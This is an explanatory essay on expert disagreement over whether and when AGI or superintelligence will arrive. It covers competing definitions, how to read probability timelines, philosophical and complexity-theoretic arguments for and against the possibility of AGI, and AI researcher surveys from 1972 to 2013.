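# Expert disagreement about whether and when AGI or superintelligence will arrive

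## What is being asked, and of whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most or all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Experts disagree about whether machines can reach either level. Among those who think it is possible, predicted dates range from 2027 to the middle of the next century and beyond. A few people argue that AGI is already here.

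The answer affects how to divide effort between two lines of work. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines, usually existing or near-term ones, behave ethically in the situations they meet, such as when a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. Value alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit human values, including when the AI is more capable than its overseers and they can no longer check its work unaided. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Both lines of work deserve attention now. The AI100 panel, an international committee that reviews the state of AI every five years, concluded in 2026 that risks once seen as science fiction are emerging while existing ethical concerns need ever more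 attention (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. Legg was suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, one of a small group who wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field had given up on the idea.

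Since then the definitions have multiplied, and they cover different machines. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical tasks and uses the term "Replacement AI" for systems that could run the economy, including physical work. A system with a serious gap in its memory, for example, might meet OpenAI's standard if it could still do most paid work, but it would fail the 2025 paper's.

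Many surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but definitions of the term differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes an older definition, under which HLMI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the later AI Impacts surveys, it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet the first definition decades before they meet the second.

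Some of the disagreement arises because the term "AGI" combines two measures. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), separates them into generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme of 2023 also scores the two measures separately, but it placed the leading language models only at a first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved the usual meaning of the term for a higher one.

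So the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model in 2023, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. A similar exchange took place in 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their test as a ladder that runs from ordinary conversation and literacy, through expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that frontier models have passed the first two stages, and that general intelligence does not require the last, since few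 humans reach it either. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, and that a collection of such results is not generality. More benchmark results would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether such results can show general intelligence.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people raising money to build it. That is a fair reason for caution about company announcements, such as OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. But people also disagree about questions that are clear enough, such as whether a company could dismiss its research staff and lose nothing.

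Superintelligence is harder to claim prematurely than AGI, because the standard is the best humans rather than a typical or well-educated person. The AGI pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, meaning that nothing about human brains suggests they are the upper limit of intelligence.

### Four questions in one

"Will we get AGI?" usually contains at least four questions, and people who seem to contradict each other are often answering different ones.

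*Is it possible in principle?* Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, says no. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever* reports her group's argument that human-level AI can never be built. Most sceptics do not go so far. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism that does not assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious ingredient machines could not have. A sceptic of this kind can accept that human-level AI is possible and still expect it to be centuries away.

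*Is it possible with present methods?* Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, has no doubt that machines can think. But he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be far more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. If he is right, current designs lack something, and the arrival date of AGI depends on how long it takes to find. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Those figures describe research by people, and the wait might be much shorter if AI systems take over much of the research. This is one reason why someone who doubts present methods need not expect AGI to arrive late.

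*Is it likely by a given year?* The answer depends on the two questions above and on money, chips, electricity and politics. A treaty that halted large training runs would delay AGI without making it any less possible.

*Would people adopt it if it existed?* A capable machine can go unused because it costs too much, the law forbids it, or customers want a human. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of priests, a job that humans might keep even if AI were better at every task. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and separates the claim that superintelligence is coming from the claim that it would transform the world almost at once. Brooks thinks that people make wildly wrong predictions because they mix up the time scales of research and deployment. They see a convincing laboratory demonstration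 and assume the technology is close to everyday use.

### How to read a timeline

A forecaster's timeline is a curve that gives, for each year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The curve never falls, because a later deadline includes every earlier one. When a forecaster says "AGI in 2061", the date is almost always one point on this curve, not a prediction that AGI will arrive in exactly that year.

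Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving. Suppose also that, if it is coming at all, half of the remaining chance falls in each successive stretch of 25 years. The curve is then

P(year) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^((year − 2026)/25))

and some of its points are these:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2036 | 19% |
| 2051 | 40% |
| 2061 | 50% |
| 2076 | 60% |
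| 2126 | 75% |
| Ever | 80% |

The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, here 2061. The curve gives a 60% chance of AGI within fifty years (by 2076) and a 75% chance within a hundred (by 2126). The 15-point difference is the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. The curve never rises above 80% because this forecaster sees a 20% chance that AGI will never arrive.

That ceiling affects the median in odd ways. If the question is "when will AGI arrive, given that it arrives at all?", the invented forecaster leaves out the 20% chance that it never does and answers 2051, ten years sooner, without changing any belief. This is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if some other event happens. Published timelines often have a different condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving takes the possibility seriously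 but has no median year.

A receding date also doesn't prove that the forecaster was foolish. If 2036 comes without AGI, and our forecaster has learned nothing else, the same curve gives a new median of 2075. Ten years without AGI have moved the median fourteen years later, partly because each one makes it a little more likely that AGI will never arrive.

Two forecasts can also be close on the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving and far apart on the 50% date. According to 80,000 Hours, pooled forecasts from users of the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, while the typical AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% dates are fourteen years apart and the 25% dates only a few, though the comparison is loose because the definitions differ. For somebody who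 wants to be ready in case AGI comes early, the 25% date is more useful.

Forecasters need a separate curve for adoption. The invented forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2076. Suppose she also thinks that, if AGI does arrive by then, there is an even chance that employers will have handed most work over to it by the same date. The chance of both is 30%. A headline that reported this as the chance of AGI would give half her actual estimate.

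### Who counts as an expert

No profession covers all four questions. 80,000 Hours puts it bluntly: there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses.

Staff at AI companies see new systems months before anyone else and know what the next ones will cost. They also own shares, draw salaries and answer to investors, and people who expect little from AI seldom go to work there. Dismissing their opinions for these reasons would be a mistake. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little.

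Academic AI researchers understand the methods and have less at stake in the answer. But a researcher can build a career on one family of algorithms without thinking about trends across the field, and forecasting is a separate skill. Safety specialists, who study how advanced systems might escape control, have usually thought longer than other researchers about what very capable AI would be like. But selection may also bias their views, because few people would enter that field if they thought such AI was centuries away.

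Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually in geopolitics. They are good at considering how often similar things have happened before. Their record covers questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

Economists know most about the fourth question: what makes firms adopt a technology, what holds them back, and how much growth follows. They have no special insight into whether a given design can reason. Philosophers can test whether an argument that AGI is impossible holds, or whether two people mean the same thing by "intelligence", but neither skill lets them predict when AGI will arrive. Cognitive scientists study what human minds do, so they are well placed to notice abilities that a benchmark leaves out. They can say less about how soon engineers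 will build those abilities into machines, or whether a machine might get the same results in another way.

### From "next year" to "never"

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published one of the shortest timelines on record. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if its human team were the best in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with most of the current acceleration due to AI itself. They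 reason that if AI speeds up AI research, more capable AI will arrive sooner and speed up the research further.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who follows the same evidence, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The gap looks enormous when each side states a single year, but smaller when both give a probability for the same event. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project did this in a debate, for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it around 20%, and they agreed that either number calls for a serious plan. Because they were using the same definitions, their disagreement is real, but it is one of degree.

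The economist Robin Hanson has said that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. In 1983, impressed by new demonstrations, he left graduate school in physics for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He came to believe that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, each time persuading people that human-level AI was close. When Bergal (2019) interviewed him, he already thought human-level AI was a century away, or perhaps several. He sees the latest advances as another false alarm. Lifland and colleagues think they are different, because no earlier demonstration sped up the research that produced it. Whether METR's estimate holds up over the next year or two will matter a lot to this disagreement.

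Peter Denning's "never" rests on an argument about tacit knowledge rather than on any trend. In *Turing's Mistake* (2026), Denning, a computer scientist, argues that much of what people know is tacit. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. Computers work only on what someone or something has encoded, and Denning holds that tacit knowledge, which lives in the body, resists encoding. He does not expect machines to stay weak, however. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he warns that networks of AI agents could develop an alien intelligence of their own and do people serious harm. Denning could therefore be right about the violinist even if Lifland and colleagues are right about the research laboratory. The two views conflict only if good research also depends on tacit knowledge, or if training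 cannot give machines knowledge that people are unable to write down.

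## Arguments about whether human-level AI and superintelligence are possible

Denning's case for "never" is one of several related arguments that address different questions. An argument may be about performance (what a machine could do) or understanding (whether a machine that did it would have anything like a mind). It may also affect only timing. Even if machines can never understand a sentence, they might still do every office job by 2050.

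### The brain and evolution as evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful argument that superintelligence is coming. It has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than a forecast that names a year. He also makes every premise conditional on there being no "defeaters", which are things that stop people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

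He supports the first premise in two ways. One is the emulation argument. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. An emulation that behaves like a person is human-level AI.

A critic who rejects the first step has to hold that something non-physical influences how the brain behaves. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is not physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong dualism this objection needs. He does not consider the matter entirely settled. The second step is weaker. Chalmers infers it from the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and from the general progress of science.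 But an emulation also needs measurements of an actual brain, and nobody yet knows how detailed they must be.

He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too long to repeat. This reply has some force, because any people who exist will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however unlikely that was. Our existence therefore does not show that the process is easy to repeat, but it does show that a physical object can be intelligent, which is enough to support the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle.

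Both arguments are about performance, and they are as compatible with AGI in 2030 as in 2400. Chalmers had other grounds for his own odds. In 2010 he thought that the hard part was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close to finding them. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

### From human level to superintelligence

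Chalmers's second premise depends on whether the method people use to reach human-level AI can easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers notes that having children, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not easy to extend. Emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. But engineers who reached human level through machine learning could improve the algorithm or train for longer. To deny that this could produce greater intelligence, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence is close to the highest possible, or that our ability to build intelligent machines stops at exactly our own level, and either would be a strange coincidence.

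The third premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine by 2000, and he thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Deep learning has weakened the second expectation, since engineers now train very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly.

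Good's reasoning needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer, and Chalmers offers 100 times as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Now suppose that the first gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but all of them together come to about 21%. (Both calculations assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers concedes that the argument fails on some scales, so the scale has to fit our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are.)

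Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they set in early. He argues that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's on any scale that also includes mice, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, sees diminishing returns in the history of science. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he points out that science already improves its own tools, but argues that its progress has stayed roughly linear while the effort put into it has grown exponentially. He adds that much of what we call a person's intelligence lies in culture and tools, so a better brain alone would not achieve very much.

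Chollet's example may be weaker evidence than it seems. Universities need decades to train more scientists, whereas a company with an AI that can do research can run as many copies of it as its chips and electricity allow. Even if discoveries keep getting harder, the supply of AI researchers might keep up if it grows with each discovery, but whether it would is an empirical question.

Speed could also make up for a lack of intelligence. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would end the series long before then, but Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of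 the effects of an intelligence explosion.

The argument also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, which many psychologists doubt it is. Chalmers restates the argument for any ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. The AI Futures Project bases its short timeline on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and that estimate is evidence about an ability of this kind. It is less clear which other abilities would improve along with it. Better programming might lead to AI that is better at science but no better at keeping the peace.

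If diminishing returns set in early, AGI remains possible, but superintelligence might come slowly over the next hundred years or not at all. If they set in late, most of the time until superintelligence will be spent reaching AGI. Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will be a decision by people or the machines not to build the next generation, rather than either limit.

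### Gödel's theorem, tacit skill and the Chinese room

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains a true sentence that the system cannot prove. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this means no machine is equal to a human mind. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system, so there is a true sentence that it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

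The usual reply is that the mathematician has less of an advantage than Lucas supposed. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could simply see that a system as complicated as a human-level mind was consistent. The mathematician can prove only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too.

Chalmers has a different reply, which is that his argument does not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. On Penrose's account the brain is still a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) notes that Penrose even allows that thinking may be a kind of computation, though not a kind that a standard computer can perform. The Gödel argument therefore concerns what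 one class of machine can do. If it succeeded, today's hardware could never equal a human mathematician in every respect, and AGI in the next century would require a new physics of the brain and machines that used it.

Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that skilled people do not follow rules, so a programmer has no rules to write down. Denning's argument about the violinist is similar. Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the AI of the time, which consisted of explicit symbols and rules, but it does not exclude a mechanism that works differently. Chalmers gives the example of connectionist processes, the kind found in neural networks, which adjust millions of numerical connections in response to examples, without anyone having to state the rule.

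Dreyfus's objection still has some force for skills that machines have few examples to learn from. Written text records little of what a plumber feels through a wrench. If no method of recording or practice can teach machines such skills, they will lag behind people in manual trades, and perhaps in nursing, for the next hundred years. They could still match people at work done through a screen, unless that work also depends on bodily skill.

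John Searle raised a different kind of objection in a thought experiment published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he matches the symbols to the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either, however good its answers.

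Many philosophers reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand even if he does not. Whether AGI will arrive does not depend on settling this dispute, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are correct. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. If Searle is right, the next hundred years could still bring machines that do all human work. Their lack of understanding would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat them, but it would hardly change their effect on jobs.

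### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim about performance, arguing in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue this again in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay in which they describe themselves as strict materialists. They accept that the brain is physical but dispute that people can therefore emulate it.

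One argument against the possibility of human-level AI is that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. On this view, a human being in a natural and social setting is a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed space of possible states. If so, no program can reproduce what such systems do, even on faster hardware.

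The argument's central formal concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters, who has written on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses will lose about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the average holding after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average, so it doesn't predict what will happen to the others.

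Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. A learning algorithm reduces its error on a set of training examples, but that error reliably predicts its later error only if the later cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so an excellent training score does not guarantee that the algorithm will do well on new cases.

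Landgrebe and Smith use the same reasoning against two standard replies. The first relies on a proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, from which some people infer that a network could represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to approximate. The second reply relies on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture and add that, even if it is true, simulating a brain would require its equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, together with its environment.

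Those are fair points against the claim that the mathematics settles the matter in favour of AGI, but they don't show that AGI is impossible. An emulation in Chalmers's sense has to behave roughly as a person does, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do on a given day. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But every human being is also only one trajectory, so one is enough for human-level intelligence.

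They also accept that brains respond well to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence, and that brains do this without a complete mathematical model of the world. They think a computer can only run models. But a program can implement a method for learning and reacting without containing a model of everything it will meet. The argument lacks a reason why every such method must fail. A trained system may still cope with new cases even if there is no guarantee that it will.

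Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines cannot handle sequences absent from their training data. In 2026, AI proved long-open mathematical conjectures, which counts against this prediction because nobody had a solution to put in the training data. Success at something more open-ended, such as running a business for several years, would be stronger evidence, because mathematics has fixed rules. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, AGI will never arrive, though useful narrower systems will continue to appear. They grant that language models are already very effective at writing software when people check the output carefully.

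### Can a machine learn human behaviour from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can find a program for human thinking by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so that such a program exists.

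They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data: as many examples as she can collect of a situation *s* paired with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. She can use any learning method, present or future. Her one constraint is memory, which limits the length of the program she produces. She succeeds if her program *A* satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

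Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Random guessing would score |B_s|/|B|. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human, guessing scores 1%, and Dr. Ingenia needs only slightly more. She has to succeed only with some small probability that meets the same condition as ε(n).

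Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable, which means that the resources it demands become astronomical as situations grow more complex. The proof borrows a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of an *n*-bit string *x* paired with a single bit *y*, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which. The two cases look easy to tell apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that they are not. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

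1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as a "behaviour", and give the samples to M.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect short program exists, M will very probably have found something better than chance. If none exists, M cannot have done so, since no short program does.
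5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds, and reveals it quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so M does not exist.

Results of this kind assume, roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one had proved it when van Rooij and colleagues wrote their paper. They conclude from the theorem that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because fitting the pieces together would be just as hard.

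The problem is in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the samples in that step can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that resemble no human behaviour. If M has to handle all of these distributions, the proof works, but it shows only that some simple functions are impossible to learn quickly, which Leslie Valiant had established as a general point in 1984. If M has to handle only human behaviour, the task's name is accurate, but M might then fail on the borrowed puzzles and still succeed on people, so there is no contradiction.

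Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. Nothing in the proof depends on the data describing human behaviour, so the same steps would "prove" that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. But a neural network learned to classify ImageNet well in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that learning to sort pictures into bright and dark ones is intractable.

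Such tasks are feasible because they have structure. Natural images have regularities, and convolutional networks suit them because their design builds in matching assumptions. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the related point that if a definition bases an AI's generality on its worst result over a broad family of tasks, adding one task chosen to defeat the AI is enough to ruin its score. People would not count as generally intelligent by that definition either.

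Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour might contain the hard-to-learn distributions after all, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. For instance, someone could scramble messages by hand with a cryptographic function that nobody can learn from its outputs. Guerzhoy answers that the intermediate steps on the paper are also behaviour, and that data which included them would be much easier to learn from. If the data left them out, the machine would face a task that no human observer could manage. If the procedure is already available as computer code, a machine doesn't need to infer it from outputs.

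Van Rooij and colleagues also present their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of real AI engineering, because real engineers have messier data than Dr. Ingenia. Noise and sampling errors do make the engineers' task harder than hers. But the theorem allows her data to come from an arbitrary distribution, which makes her task harder than theirs, so it doesn't establish a lower bound. Existing systems also suggest that it doesn't. Dr. Ingenia only has to predict human behaviour slightly better than random guessing, and language models do much better than that when they predict the next word a person wrote. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations, but they expect the resources required to grow explosively as complexity rises. This is an empirical forecast, and without the theorem it needs empirical evidence to support it.

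Evolution poses a further difficulty for the paper's broader claim that *creating* human-level cognition is intractable, because evolution is a physical process that created it. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can do this in a feasible time, then either a basic assumption of complexity theory is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument does not affect the formal theorem, which is about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution did not learn that way. But it suggests that the theorem, even if someone repaired it, would rule out only one way of creating human-level cognition.

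A repaired theorem would be about performance, and would rule out, for the next hundred years and well beyond, any machine that learned from data to behave like a person across the full range of situations. But AGI as most people define it has to do the work people do, and need not do it the way they do. A system that found new drugs by methods no chemist would use might fail Dr. Ingenia's test and still replace the chemist. Only the paper's objection to the word "inevitable" holds without repair. No one has a procedure guaranteed to produce AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists.

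### Impossible, or impossible with present methods

Well-known critics of language models often appear in the press alongside van Rooij or Landgrebe, though many of them are making a different claim. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, argued in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He thinks language models lack one, but the paper's title suggests he believes human-level AI is possible.

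Guerzhoy sorts such objections by what a computer scientist would have to prove to establish them. "Language models will never reason" might mean that no computer can reason; that a network of this design cannot represent what reasoning requires, whatever its training; or that a suitable network exists but training on a feasible amount of data will not find it. Guerzhoy places LeCun's argument in the third group, because large networks can probably represent a world model, but LeCun doubts that text alone can teach them one. Many sceptical arguments belong in this group, including some that sound much stronger.

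If systems can't learn enough from text, engineers can try video, robots or practice in simulated worlds, but a flawed design would have to be replaced. Gary Marcus has long argued for hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning, and in polls many AI researchers also doubt that enlarging present systems will be enough. But Guerzhoy reads part of Marcus's case as a claim that human-level language is intractable for any computer. If that claim were right, it would count against hybrids too.

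Sceptics who doubt only present methods, like Joscha Bach, are arguing about when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible. If language models levelled off below AGI, that would be strong evidence against AGI in 2027 but much weaker evidence against AGI by 2126, because a hundred years leaves time for several changes of method. AlexNet, the neural network that learned to classify ImageNet images in 2012, came only fourteen years before the systems of 2026.

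## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2024

Most AI researchers have never published an argument about whether AGI is possible, but thousands have answered surveys about when it might arrive. These surveys reflect ordinary opinion in the field better than essays by its most outspoken members do, although a whole field can be wrong about its own future. They also span more than fifty years, so they show how the predicted dates have changed.

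### The early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and he published the results in 1973. He asked how many years would pass before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces five figures from his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty.

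These add up to only 62%, and no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 17%. The figures are probably head counts mislabelled as percentages. If so, 62 people answered, and 25 of them (40%) expected to wait more than fifty years. The median answer was fifty years, a period that ended in 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

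In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave their field its name, and the organisers polled them with wireless voting devices. One question was when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 23 expected this within fifty years, 50 thought it would take longer, and 50 said never.

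The high number of "nevers" depended on the question. When the organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said never. Some voters may have thought the phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" in the earlier question included feelings or consciousness, which a machine might lack even if it could do all of a person's work.

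Two other polls from this period were small. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 people gave 2045 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level AI. People who attend such conferences already take AGI seriously, so these results reveal little about the rest of the field.

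### Four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013

To get a wider sample, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. They used the older and easier definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which a machine only has to match an ordinary person in most professions. They told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption, and asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

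Müller and Bostrom chose groups with different attitudes. Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus was a keynote speaker, were often critical of large claims about the field. Of the 88 invited, 43 replied, and their median for the 50% date was 2048. At two AGI conferences, most attendees were technical researchers committed to building general AI, and the 72 who replied had a median of 2040. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence had a median of 2050, but only 26 of about 250 replied. Of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, 29 replied, and their median was also 2050.

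Estimates from the philosophy conference, which had invited one of AI's best-known critics, and from the conference of AGI enthusiasts were only eight years apart. The groups differed more about when HLMI would be 90% likely to have arrived. The AGI group gave 2065, the most cited authors 2070, the philosophy conference 2080 and the Greek association 2093.

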